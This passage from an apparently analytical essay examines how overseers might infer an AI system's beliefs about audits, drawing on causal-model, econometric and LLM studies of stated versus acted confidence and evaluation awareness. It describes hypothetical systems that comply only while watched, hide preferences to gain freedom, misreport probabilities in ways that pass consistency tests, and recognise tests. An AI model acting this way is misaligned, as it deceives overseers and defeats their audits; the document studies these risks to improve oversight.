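| | Dislike of violating (F) | p | Expected cost of audits (I) | Value of violating | Value if it knows audits have stopped |
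|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Principled system** | 1.2 | 0.06 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| **Cautious system** | 0.2 | 0.26 | 1.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 |

Overseers might offer the systems a bonus for violating, which the systems would receive whether or not there was an audit. Both systems would refuse any bonus below 0.5 and accept any above it. But if they learned that audits had stopped, the principled system would keep complying and the cautious one would start violating.

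An overseer who thought the system 95 per cent likely to be principled would stop auditing, as in the earlier example of a system with unknown preferences. If the overseer announced this and the system was cautious instead, it would violate the rules every time. The overseer could not have predicted this from a long record of compliance, because a principled system and a cautious one would have produced the same record.

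Stopping audits in secret wouldn't distinguish the two systems either, at least at first, because the cautious one would still think p was 0.26. A higher penalty might distinguish them. If the penalty rose from 4 to 8, the principled system would need a bonus of 0.74 to violate and the cautious one would need 1.54. To interpret these numbers, though, the overseer would have to know that the new penalty was twice as bad for the system as the old one.

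The system may also act with the future in mind, as the Responder did. A third system might have the same p as the principled one, 0.06, and dislike violating as little as the cautious one does. It complies because it expects a clean record to earn it more freedom later, which it values at 1. Its reasons for complying add up to 0.2 + 0.3 + 1 = 1.5, the same total as the other two. Even an overseer who knew p exactly couldn't tell this system from the principled one by its compliance.

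Clifton notes that agents in strategic settings sometimes act to hide their private information. The third system has a reason to do this because its plan depends on overseers thinking it is principled. If it suspected that a bonus was a test, it might refuse a much larger bonus than the principled system would.

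## Which data and assumptions narrow the range of possible beliefs

Watching an AI system comply in one version of the audit game reveals very little about p, the probability it assigns to an audit. An overseer can learn more by changing the stakes until the system's behaviour changes. Suppose the overseer slowly raises g, the gain from an unaudited violation, and the system switches from complying to violating when g reaches 1. At that point the two actions are worth the same to it, so (1 − p)g = pl, where l is what it loses if an audit catches it. With g = 1, this becomes

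p/(1 − p) = 1/l.

So p is 0.5 if the loss is 1, 0.2 if the loss is 4, and 0.01 if the loss is 99. The switching point can be measured precisely, but it depends on both p and the loss, and measuring it again on a thousand similar tasks would not separate them.

A second measurement has to include something the overseer already knows. One option is to add a fine, say 4 in the same units as the gain, to the system's existing loss. The system should now switch at a gain of 1 + 4p/(1 − p). Another is to find the switching point on tasks where the system knows the audit rate is 50 per cent. On those tasks, it should switch when the gain equals the loss.

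| Loss if audited | p | Switching gain with an extra fine of 4 | Switching gain at a known audit rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 2 | 4 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 1.04 | 99 |

Either measurement would tell these three systems apart, but each needs an assumption that the systems' choices can't confirm. A fine of 4 must matter as much to the system during an audit as a gain of 4 does without one, which is the problem of finding a prize worth the same in every state. The known audit rate helps only if the system believes it and would lose as much on those tasks as on the others. The experiment must also leave p unchanged, but a system that keeps meeting the same task with different gains and fines may well conclude that someone is studying it and raise its estimate of p.

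### Predicting a system in a new environment

Overseers can vary the stakes only on tasks they observe, but they often care most about unobserved tasks. Bellot and colleagues study how far observers can predict a system's decisions in one environment from its behaviour in another.

A structural causal model represents the system's beliefs. Each variable in it is a function of some of the other variables and of unobserved factors, which have probabilities. An intervention replaces one variable's function with a fixed value and leaves the other functions unchanged. The system chooses rationally given its model, and its utility ranges from 0 to 1.

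Grounding is the assumption that the system's model is accurate in the environment where researchers observe it. Bellot and colleagues think this assumption might be reasonable if developers trained the system in that environment by reinforcement learning. If the measured variables include whether an audit happens, grounding requires p to equal the actual audit rate there. An overseer who assumes grounding has therefore assumed the value of p in the training environment, and still doesn't know what the system expects elsewhere.

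The paper's main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease. The outcome also depends on blood pressure, which is at a particular level in 40 per cent of patients. Treatment 1 works for all of those patients, and treatment 0 works for half of them. Suppose the AI has to treat people who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. The data don't show how the other 60 per cent would fare, because nobody has observed them at that blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that fit all the observations perfectly but favour opposite treatments.

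| Share of patients who do well once everyone takes the second drug | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **First model** | 20% | 80% |
| **Second model** | 80% | 40% |
| **Lowest share that fits the data** | 20% | 40% |
| **Highest share that fits the data** | 80% | 100% |

The preference gap is how much better the AI thinks one decision is than another. The gap in favour of treatment 1 could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap in favour of treatment 0 could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Without data, both minimums would be −1. The observations narrow the AI's possible beliefs, but not enough to rule out either treatment.

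Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable in a new situation if observers can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one. Their first theorem covers interventions that set some variables to fixed values z, when the AI has observed the context c. The AI is weakly predictable exactly when there are two decisions d and d* for which

u · m / (m + r) − (u′ · m′ + r′) / (m′ + r′) > 0.

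Here m is the probability that c and z both occur when the AI takes decision d, r is the probability that z does not occur, and u is the AI's average utility when c and z both occur. Primed letters are the same quantities for d*. The first fraction is the lowest expected utility d could have after the intervention, and the second is the highest d* could have. Observers can therefore rule out d* only if its best case is worse than the worst case of some alternative. In the medical example there is no context, so both denominators equal 1 and the formula reduces to the subtractions above. If the inequality fails for every pair of decisions, there are two models that fit the data but imply different decisions.

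### A system that overseers see only while they watch

The theorem implies that if an overseer has only ever seen a system while watching it, the overseer's records rule out nothing about what the system will do when nobody is watching. Let z mean that nobody is watching, and let q be the share of recorded tasks for which z was true. In this case q is 0, so the left-hand side of the inequality is −1, its lowest possible value. (Strictly, this is a limiting case, because the theorem assumes that every combination of events has some chance of occurring.) The result holds even if the system is perfectly rational, has accurate beliefs about the environment where it was observed, and lets the overseer see exactly how much utility it gets.

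A few unwatched tasks would not help much. Suppose complying always gave the system a utility of 1 on the recorded unwatched tasks, and violating always gave it 0. Without further context, the left-hand side is then q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. Even with such one-sided evidence, the overseer could rule out violations only if more than half of the recorded tasks were unwatched.

The bound is so wide because unwatched tasks may differ from the rest in ways that also affect the outcome. For example, overseers may leave only easy tasks unwatched. If they instead choose at random which tasks to watch, and the system knows this, they can learn from even rare unwatched tasks what utility to expect from each action when watching stops. Bellot and colleagues show more generally that assumptions about which variables share hidden causes can tighten the bounds. But overseers would still need records of tasks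 that the system thought nobody was watching, and these may be hard to collect if the system suspects hidden monitoring.

Telling an AI that oversight has changed, without saying how, makes it even less predictable. Bellot and colleagues prove that if an AI knows only that the causes of some variables have changed, observers can't rule out any decision, whatever they saw before. The lower limit on every preference gap is then −1. Partial information about the change may help. In the medical example, suppose the AI moves to an older population where, for unknown reasons, 90 per cent of patients have the relevant blood pressure. For these patients, the lower limits are −0.55 for treatment 1 and −1 for treatment 0.

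Observing the system in several environments also helps if it is grounded in all of them, because observers can then use the best available bound for each decision. Overseers might vary the penalty, the type of task and the visibility of audits in separate experiments, then combine the results to predict what happens when all three change.

### Relaxing grounding and other assumptions

A system's beliefs may be only roughly accurate in the environment where researchers observe it. Bellot and colleagues recalculate the medical example assuming that the AI's probability for any event can be wrong by up to 0.1. The two limits fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. These are estimates from random sampling, and calculating the worst case directly gives −0.6 and −0.9. So small errors in the AI's beliefs loosen the bounds somewhat but don't make them useless.

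The system may also fail to notice small differences between its options. In that case, observers can rule out a decision only if an alternative is better by more than a threshold λ.

For overseers, the most doubtful assumption is probably that they can observe the system's utility. A medical AI may pursue its own idea of health instead of the biomarker its developers measure. If nothing connects the two, the data don't restrict the preference gap. If the AI considers a patient healthy in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the biomarker indicates health, the limits in the example become −0.64 and −0.82. An overseer could use this approach if it had reason to think the system's goals were close to the intended ones, but it would be mistaken if the system were only pretending to share those goals.

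Some beliefs are hard to infer even when the environment stays the same, because they concern what would have happened otherwise. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI believes that its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person would have done equally well as a member of another group. Suppose people in one group do well 70 per cent of the time. The AI might believe that they would always have done well in the other group, or that they never would have. It could therefore believe that being in the other group would have changed their success rate by anything from −0.7 to 0.3. This range always has a width of 1 and includes 0, so an observer can never infer from behaviour that an AI believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are close to fair.

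Beliefs about harm are easier to narrow. Under the paper's definition, a decision harms someone if they would have been better off under a default decision. Overall, 60 per cent of patients do well on treatment 1 and 40 per cent on treatment 0. The AI could believe that everyone who does well on treatment 0 also does well on treatment 1, in which case choosing treatment 1 harms nobody. It could also believe that the two groups don't overlap, in which case choosing treatment 1 harms 40 per cent of patients. The paper's formula gives the same range here, but it seems to contain a mistake, because if both treatments always worked, it would imply that choosing either one harmed everyone.

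### What changes the overseer but not the stakes

Grounding requires the system's beliefs to be accurate wherever overseers observe it. Economists can study competing firms' beliefs with much weaker assumptions. A firm's decision to open a shop depends on what it expects its rivals to do, and economists usually assume these expectations are correct on average, as they would be in equilibrium. Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, show how to estimate a firm's beliefs without this assumption.

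Aguirregabiria (2019), in *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition*, explains the method with two firms that each choose between two prices. The audit game has the same structure. Suppose the overseer has inferred the value of violating, Q, from how often a noisy system complies. Then

Q = g − p(g + l).

This is one equation with three unknowns. If the overseer knows g and l, it can solve for p, which is (g − Q)/(g + l). With a gain of 1, a loss of 4 and Q = −0.5, p is 0.3. The calculation works only if g + l is not zero, because a system that gets the same payoff from a violation with or without an audit has no reason to act on its beliefs about audits.

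If the overseer doesn't know g and l, it needs what economists call an exclusion restriction, a variable that changes the rival's behaviour without directly changing one's own payoffs. The wages a competitor pays are an example. If a firm raises its prices when its competitor's wages go up, and those wages don't affect the firm's own costs or revenue, it must be doing so because it now expects the competitor to behave differently.

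The number of auditors on duty might play this role for an AI system. More auditors make an audit more likely, without necessarily changing the system's gain from a violation or its loss when an audit catches it. Suppose the gain is 1, the loss is 4, and the system knows how many auditors are on duty.

| Auditors on duty | p | Value of violating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | −1 |

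The overseer can infer only the last column. Going from two auditors to four lowers the value of violating by 0.5, and going from two to eight lowers it by 1.5. Each drop equals the increase in p multiplied by g + l, so dividing one drop by the other cancels the unknown payoffs and shows that the first increase in p is a third as large as the second.

The ratio is enough to test whether the system's beliefs are accurate. If the actual audit rates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the increase from the lowest rate to the middle one is half the increase from the lowest to the highest. The system's beliefs give a ratio of one third, so it must be wrong about at least one of the rates. But the test can miss some errors. Actual rates of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 also give a ratio of one third, even though the system underestimates all three.

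To obtain p itself, Aguirregabiria and Magesan add points at which the researcher already knows the beliefs, and two are enough. If the overseer knows that p is 0.1 with two auditors and 0.4 with eight, it can conclude that p is 0.2 with four. It can also work out the payoffs. Between two and eight auditors, the value of violating falls by 1.5 while p rises by 0.3, so g + l is 5. With two auditors, 0.5 = g − 0.1 × 5, so the gain g is 1 and the loss l is 4. These results depend on the overseer already knowing two of the three beliefs.

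### Where beliefs might be correct

Aguirregabiria and Magesan applied their method to the location of chain restaurants. Aguirregabiria describes the data as covering McDonald's and Burger King in the early years of the British fast-food industry. Burger King was less likely to open a shop where it already had several, but the number of McDonald's shops there seemed to have almost no effect on its decision. This is hard to explain if Burger King correctly anticipated what McDonald's would do.

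The exclusion restriction in this study is the competitor's network of shops in the previous year. That network affects the competitor's costs of expanding, and so its behaviour, but Aguirregabiria and Magesan assume that it does not directly affect the firm's own profit. For the known beliefs, they assume that each firm correctly predicted its competitor's behaviour in markets near the competitor's existing shops, and they leave the firm's beliefs about more distant markets unrestricted.

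They found significant evidence of biased beliefs, and found that assuming accurate beliefs made competition look less important to the firms than it was. The same mistake could make audits seem to matter less to an AI system than they do. Suppose that going from two auditors to eight raises the audit rate from 0.1 to 0.7, but the system believes it rises only to 0.4. An overseer who assumed that the system knew the true rates would divide 1.5 by 0.6 instead of 0.3 and conclude that g + l is 2.5, half its real value.

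An overseer would need some equivalent of the nearby markets, where the system's beliefs are probably correct, such as tasks with a long history of published audits. Evidence from firms gives this some support. Aguirregabiria describes research on the British electricity market, where companies' bids varied widely in the first year after deregulation but were very stable after three years, although demand and costs had changed little. But experience may not be enough. In the Texas electricity market, large firms responded well to their competitors while small ones bid badly, apparently because their bidding departments were less skilled. An AI system also gains experience from its tasks only if it remembers them or its developers train it on the results.

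Researchers could also use beliefs that the players report for some situations, as *Identification and estimation of dynamic games* (Aguirregabiria and Magesan, 2012), an earlier version of the paper, notes. An overseer could ask the system for p only on tasks where it has little reason to lie, and use the answers to work out p on the others. The method would then need honest answers at only two points.

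*Identification of Non-Equilibrium Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data* (Aguirregabiria and Xie, 2021) shows that researchers can test whether a player's beliefs are accurate by changing the other players' payoffs in an experiment while keeping the player's own payoffs constant. An overseer could copy this by giving the system a series of tasks that differ only in how much it is told an audit costs the overseer (1, 3 or 8).

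This approach could fail in several ways:

- The system may not believe what it hears about the overseer's costs or staffing.
- More auditors may also mean more careful audits. The overseer would then be measuring the system's beliefs about getting caught, instead of its beliefs about audits.
- Staffing may affect the penalty. If busy overseers let small violations pass, l changes along with p and no longer cancels out.
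- The variable may have no effect on p. In the earlier calculation with a common prior, p stayed at 0.2 whatever an undetected violation cost the overseer, and a change that leaves p alone can't help to measure it.

The system's beliefs are harder to narrow down when it has several overseers. If two teams might audit the system, and its loss depends on whether one, the other or both catch it, its behaviour depends on three separate probabilities. Aguirregabiria points out that in games with more than two players, even complete knowledge of the payoffs isn't enough to determine a player's beliefs. To learn how the system's beliefs about the two teams change, an overseer would need each team's circumstances to vary enough separately from the other's.

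### Reporting a range

The methods so far require the overseer to know what information the system has, such as how many auditors it thinks are on duty. The overseer often won't know whether the system has noticed a log file or recognised a test. Some economists handle this by reporting every answer that fits the data under at least one assumption about the players' information.

Suppose a fixed schedule determines which tasks overseers audit, and the records of 1,000 tasks are as follows.

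| | Audited | Not audited |
|---|---|---|
| **Complied** | 250 | 500 |
| **Violated** | 25 | 225 |

The overseer doesn't know what clues the system had, but assumes that the system interpreted them correctly. Audits happened on a third of the tasks on which the system complied and a tenth of those on which it violated, so p must have averaged 1/3 and 0.1 on those tasks, though the overseer doesn't know what it was on any particular task. A rational system complies only when p is at least g/(g + l), so this threshold can't be above 1/3. It violates only when p is at most the threshold, so the threshold can't be below 0.1. The system therefore loses between two and nine times as much from an audited violation as it gains from an unaudited one.

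Stronger assumptions don't necessarily give a better answer. If the system had no clues about which tasks would be audited, audits would be equally common whether it complied or violated, but they aren't. If it always knew in advance, it would never have violated on an audited task, but it did so 25 times. No values of gain and loss fit the records under either assumption.

In work published in 2013 and 2016, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris developed a general version of this idea, which they call Bayes correlated equilibrium. The researcher specifies the least that the players might know, and the method gives every outcome that could occur in equilibrium if they know at least that much. The range can be narrow or wide. In the original audit game with a common prior, p was 0.2 whatever else the system had learned, while in the game about asking for a review, p could take any value.

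In *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games*, Koh (2021) develops a related method for situations in which the players see each other's actions and still don't want to change their own. Koh tests each possible set of payoffs by checking whether some equilibrium would produce the observed data. This check is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Koh's application is also to McDonald's and Burger King, but in the United States.

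Common assumptions about what McDonald's and Burger King knew were too strong, because sometimes no payoffs fitted the data. With no assumptions about the firms' information, the range of possible payoffs was too wide to be useful. Koh got informative results by assuming that McDonald's accurately knew the hidden factors affecting its own profits, while Burger King might know nothing about its own. This seems a sensible compromise, though it relies on outside knowledge about the two companies. Overseers would need similar knowledge about what an AI system can see, which they might get by controlling its access to files and messages.

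Koh's stability condition gives a narrower range than Bergemann and Morris's method. But no pair of actions in the audit game is stable, so an overseer would have to use the wider range there.

As Koh notes, the two approaches relax different assumptions. Studies of biased beliefs, such as Aguirregabiria and Magesan's, allow players' beliefs to be wrong but assume that the researcher knows what information the players have. Koh does not assume that the researcher knows this information, but does assume that players share a prior and have correct beliefs. An overseer may know neither what an AI system has noticed nor whether the system interprets it correctly.

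The overseer can allow for some error, much as Bellot and colleagues do when they relax grounding. Suppose the system's average p for each action can differ from the actual audit frequency by up to 0.05. Given the records of 1,000 tasks, the threshold can then be anywhere from 0.05 to about 0.38, which puts the loss between about 1.6 and 19 times the gain. If the error can be as large as 0.1, the system might have been certain, each time it committed a violation, that no audit would happen, so the records no longer put an upper limit on its loss.

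## What language models say they believe, and what they do

Overseers could skip most of these inferences by asking an AI system for p, the probability it assigns to an audit. Scoring rules can't guarantee an honest answer if an audit changes how much the system values a reward. But overseers can check whether the answer fits what the system does, and this is easier with language models than with people. A person who remembers stating a probability may adjust a later decision to match it. A language model normally carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so researchers can ask for a probability in one and a decision in another, as often as they like.

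### Two tests of a stated probability

In their work on medical diagnosis, Yamin and colleagues question a model in two separate conversations. In one, they describe a patient and ask for the probability of a disease. In the other, they give the same description and ask the model to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. They then compare both answers with whether the patient had the disease.

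Their first test is whether the decision reveals something about the patient that the stated probability left out. If θ is the truth, a the decision and r the stated probability, the model passes when

P(θ | r, a) = P(θ | r).

Suppose a system in the audit game states a 30 per cent chance of an audit on each of 200 tasks. It complies on 100 of them and violates on the other 100. If audits happened on 30 tasks in each group, its choices give no information about audits beyond its stated estimates. If audits happened on 50 of the tasks where it complied and 10 of those where it violated, its choices reflected differences in audit risk that its stated estimates left out.

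An honest rational agent passes this test whatever its goals. Its observations affect its choices only through its probabilities, so two tasks with the same probability of an audit offer it the same expected utilities. Any remaining variation in its choices is noise, unrelated to the truth. The overseer therefore doesn't need to know how much the agent gains from a violation or loses by getting caught. Yamin and colleagues also allow for a good deal of noise. The agent only has to favour better actions, as a Boltzmann-rational agent does, and it may also give some weight to a default policy.

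The only assumption about preferences is that utility depends on the action and the truth but not directly on the evidence. Without it, we could explain any behaviour by saying that the agent likes taking that action when it sees that evidence. An odd consequence is that a system with a trained habit can fail the test even though it has nothing to hide. Suppose training has taught a system to comply whenever a process copies its log files, and the system has no opinion about audits. It fails if it states the same probability whether or not it sees the copying.

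The test also requires that the decision doesn't affect the truth. A diagnosis meets this requirement because it can't change whether a patient is already ill, but a violation might not meet it, because it might attract an audit.

A system that chose at random and stated random probabilities would pass the first test, so Yamin and colleagues add a second, which is whether choices shift with the stated probability in a consistent way. Let d_a be how much more action a is worth when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy, and let q_a(r) be the share of cases with stated probability r in which the model takes action a. The model passes if there are some values of d_a, not all equal, for which

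Σ q_a(r) · d_a

never falls as r rises, where the sum runs over the actions.

The test is simple when there are only two actions, as in the audit game. A system passes if it violates on 60, 40 and 20 per cent of tasks when it puts the chance of an audit at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 respectively. A system that violates on 20, 40 and 60 per cent also passes, because the test assumes nothing about what the system wants, and the system might want to get caught. One that violates on 60, 20 and 40 per cent fails.

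Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests exactly when its answers and decisions could have come from a nearly rational agent that really holds the stated beliefs. They stress that passing is closer to failing to refute those beliefs than to confirming them, and that a sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting. For example, a system might always state half its real probability, so that 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 become 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4. Its choices would carry no information beyond the stated numbers, because anyone could double those to get the real ones. Halving would also keep the tasks in the same order, so the system would pass the second test whenever an honest one would.

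### Results for four models

Yamin and colleagues ran the tests in four clinical settings: structural heart disease, diabetes, children with a fever, and children who won't stop crying. They used public patient data for the first two and an expert's statistical models for the other two. In each setting, they sampled 200 cases and repeated the questions five times.

Every model failed the first test in every setting on a sensitive statistical measure. Rescaling the stated probabilities to match actual disease rates did not help. To measure the size of the failures, Yamin and colleagues trained a separate program to predict the disease from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the decision together. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the program's squared error on average.

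| Model | Reduction in error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-4 Scout** | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |
| **GPT-5, minimal reasoning** | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| **GPT-5, high reasoning** | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |

For every model but Llama, then, the stated probability contained most of the information in the decision. Adding the decision reduced the error by 16 per cent on average in the heart disease setting, but only 2 per cent in the fever setting.

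The models did better on the second test. In 9 of the 16 combinations of model and setting, choices clearly moved in one direction as the stated probability rose, and in 6 others the data were consistent with this. Only Llama in the fever setting clearly failed.

A model can act on its stated probabilities even if they are inconsistent with each other. The probability of a disease should equal the average of its probabilities given each possible answer to a further question, weighted by how likely each answer is. All the models violated this rule, usually by much more than a program trained on the true probabilities did, and the models that did well on the other tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

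*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures a similar kind of incoherence in money. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone finds acceptable one by one but together guarantee a loss. In 100 cases involving share prices, the forecasts of the model GPT-OSS-120B would have allowed a guaranteed profit averaging 0.2 per cent of the amount staked. This is small, but rounding could explain a profit of at most 0.005 per cent. Savage's agents would never allow such a profit, so a language model's probabilities at best approximate the kind his theorem describes.

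### What the models seem to want

In May 2026, Yamin and colleagues used these stated probabilities to infer the same four models' preferences. They looked for the penalties for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained each model's decisions, and also asked the models what penalties they were using. The table shows how often each model's decisions matched the best choice under each set of penalties.

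| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from decisions | Inferred costs, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5, high reasoning** | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| **GPT-5, minimal reasoning** | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 41% | 73% | 95% |
| **Llama-4 Scout** | 55% | 61% | 85% |

All of the models misjudged their own preferences, exaggerating how much worse they considered a missed illness than a false alarm. Telling them how heavily to weigh each type of error usually moved their decisions in the right direction, but those of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning moved the wrong way in a quarter of settings.

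In the experiment behind the last column, researchers took the probability each model had stated in a separate conversation and added it to the prompt for that model's decision. This should not affect a rational agent, which would learn only its own opinion. But the models became much more willing to diagnose instead of deferring, as if the penalty for deferring had increased.

Giving the models the true probability had a similar effect. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much each model's decisions would improve if its beliefs became accurate and its costs stayed the same. These predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements. When they allowed the costs to change as well, the correlation rose to 0.75. This counts against trying to learn a system's preferences by telling it the audit rate, since that method assumes that new information about the rate doesn't change the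 preferences.

The inferred costs depend on how accurately the model states its beliefs. Yamin and colleagues found that random errors of about 10 per cent in the probabilities changed the typical cost ratio by no more than 2.5 per cent. A consistent distortion would matter much more. A model that makes a diagnosis whenever it assigns the disease a probability above 0.2 treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. If the model always stated half the probability it assigned, researchers would put its threshold at 0.1 and conclude that it treated a missed illness as nine times as bad.

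### Bets, tools and challenges

Earlier experiments found much larger gaps between what models say and what they do. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the probabilities of future events from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed them the market's odds and asked them to bet. In every setting, each model bet in the direction its stated beliefs implied at most 79 per cent of the time, and some strong models, including the GPT series, usually bet against their stated beliefs.

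Most of the models understood the task. When the market gave a fair coin a 25 per cent chance of landing heads, all but one consistently bet on heads. When betting on real events, they usually chose the same side whether they were instructed to maximise their winnings or the logarithm of their wealth. This suggests that something steady lay behind the bets, but that it wasn't the probability the models had stated. The mismatch may be partly because they saw the market's odds only when they came to bet. A sensible forecaster who sees that the market's estimate differs might move towards it, but that alone would rarely justify betting on the other side.

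In another experiment, Pal and colleagues let the models look up the answers to trivia questions. Models were usually more likely to look up an answer when they had stated low confidence, but the link was moderate, and almost absent for some models. When a user told a model that its answer was wrong, the model's confidence only partly predicted whether it would back down. Models whose stated confidence was more accurate were hardly more likely to act on it. The average correlation was 0.17, though with seven models this is a rough estimate.

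*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar failure in models that could decline to answer. The models' stated confidence was often informative, but they kept answering even when the penalty for a mistake was high. So if an AI system broke a rule despite a heavy penalty, an overseer might wrongly infer that it believed audits were rare, when it was not responding to the penalty at all.

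*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tests whether a model's stated confidence is an estimate of being right. In the experiments, a model answers a question, reports its confidence and then decides whether to give the answer to a user. The reported confidence had more to do with whether the model would stand by its answer than with whether the answer was correct. If the same is true of beliefs about audits, a system might report a high p because it has already decided to comply, instead of complying because p is high.

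Newer models seem more consistent. Smolin and Wilder gave models the same decision in three forms: as a probability threshold, as a statement of how bad each kind of error would be, and as a bet. For example, acting on anything above a 33 per cent chance is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to accepting a bet at odds of two to one. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the question mentioned a bet, but the strongest models showed little of this effect. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted their decisions more than 90 per cent as well as all their other answers combined. Since Smolin and Wilder used different tasks from Pal and colleagues, we can't attribute the whole improvement to better models.

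A model may not have a single belief even about one question. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An overseer who asks a system for p may therefore get the belief from one run, while the run that later decides whether to violate a rule may have reached a different one.

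Fine-tuning can make models more inconsistent. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that leading models rarely contradict themselves when asked the same question repeatedly, but models fine-tuned on narrow tasks often do, including on questions about AI safety and about themselves. Researchers who study deception often train models to have a particular fault, and call these models model organisms. Their statements about their overseers may be a poor guide to what ordinary models believe.

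### General principles and particular choices

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the principles that models endorse with the choices they make in specific situations. They wrote 23 general questions on topics such as morality, risk and fairness, and asked each in ten different wordings. They then checked how often the models followed the same principle in concrete cases. Between the general questions and the concrete cases, the share of answers that favoured a principle changed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and about 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

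Some of the changes are hard to defend. GPT-4.1 said employees should earn according to their contribution. When a colleague who contributed less demanded an equal bonus, it attributed the demand to self-interest. When GPT-4.1 was itself the colleague in the question, it said that performance was hard to measure.

Other changes are not really inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five was acceptable, but wouldn't steer a car into two people to save five, and someone could reasonably hold both views. One of the general questions also asks whether *people* value looks over money in a partner, which isn't about the model's own preferences. The averages therefore probably overstate the inconsistency.

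The comparison had to leave out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84 per cent of the general questions, although it did choose in concrete cases. Overseers could easily face the same difficulty, since a system might decline to estimate the probability of an audit and still act as if it had an estimate.

### Recognising a test

Most research on what models believe about their overseers concerns whether they believe the current task is a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. After showing a model each record, they asked it up to five yes-or-no questions about where the record came from, and scored the record by the share of answers that pointed to a test.

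Li and colleagues report how often a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real record, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Among models from the same company, the newest always did best. Their work builds on an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues, where values in 2025 reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

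These figures measure how well a system tells tests from real tasks, and they don't determine p. Suppose one system puts the probability of being in a test at 0.03 for every test and 0.02 for every real task, while another puts it at 0.9 and 0.5. Both would score 1, because both rank every test above every real task. But if overseers audit tests and nothing else, the first system would always violate the rule in the audit game, while the second would always comply.

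What a system concludes from a suspicious clue depends on how common it thinks tests are. Suppose it notices such a clue in 80 per cent of tests and 20 per cent of real tasks. If it thinks half its tasks are tests, then by Bayes' rule the clue raises the probability that it is being tested to 0.8. If it thinks one in 20 is a test, the clue raises the probability only to 0.17, which is below the threshold for complying. The benchmark doesn't measure how common the system thinks tests are.

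Believing that a task is a test does not always encourage good behaviour either. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In the audit game, such a system might be certain that someone is watching and still expect to lose nothing by misbehaving.

### Mentioning it and acting on it

A model that can recognise a test when asked may never say so unprompted. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six openly available models 1,000 questions from a test of honesty, with three attempts at each. They then used another model to check the answers for signs of awareness of being tested. It found none in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers, and most of the signs it did find were weak or ambiguous.

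Leading models can mention being evaluated much more often in tests of misbehaviour. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in which it could scheme against its developers. Models that don't reason in writing before answering mentioned it less than 1 per cent of the time, but their behaviour didn't clearly suggest they were unaware of it. Unprompted mentions therefore give only a lower limit on how often models recognise tests.

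It is harder to tell whether models act on this recognition. In the study by Heidari and colleagues, at most 0.2 per cent of any model's answers showed it adapting strategically to a test. But the judge had only the text, so it would have missed a model that adapted without saying so. Unchanged behaviour is also ambiguous, because a system that follows the rules equally well in tests and in real use may not have detected the difference, or may have detected it but had no goal that would lead it to break them.

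Stronger evidence comes from experiments that alter a model's internal activity. Li and colleagues cite several, including work by the AI company Anthropic, in which strengthening or weakening the patterns associated with tests changed how safely models behaved. This suggests that some models do act on the distinction, although Li and colleagues did not study this themselves.

### Changes with training and wording

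Heidari and colleagues also followed two Olmo models, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. The table shows how often each version's answers contained at least a weak sign of awareness.

| Stage of training | Olmo3-7B | Olmo3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting text only** | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| **After imitating good answers** | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| **After learning from preferred answers** | 2.5% | 3.8% |
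| **After training to reason** | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Anthropic reported a larger change in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Li and colleagues summarise as a rise from 20 to 80 per cent during training. They also cite evidence that, after training aimed only at improving its abilities, OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it was being assessed.

No one could have predicted any of these figures just by assuming that the models are rational, because a rational system can start with any prior and doesn't have to say what it is thinking. A rise in mentions of testing might mean that the system now considers tests more likely. It might equally mean that its beliefs haven't changed but it has learned to write down more of its reasoning.

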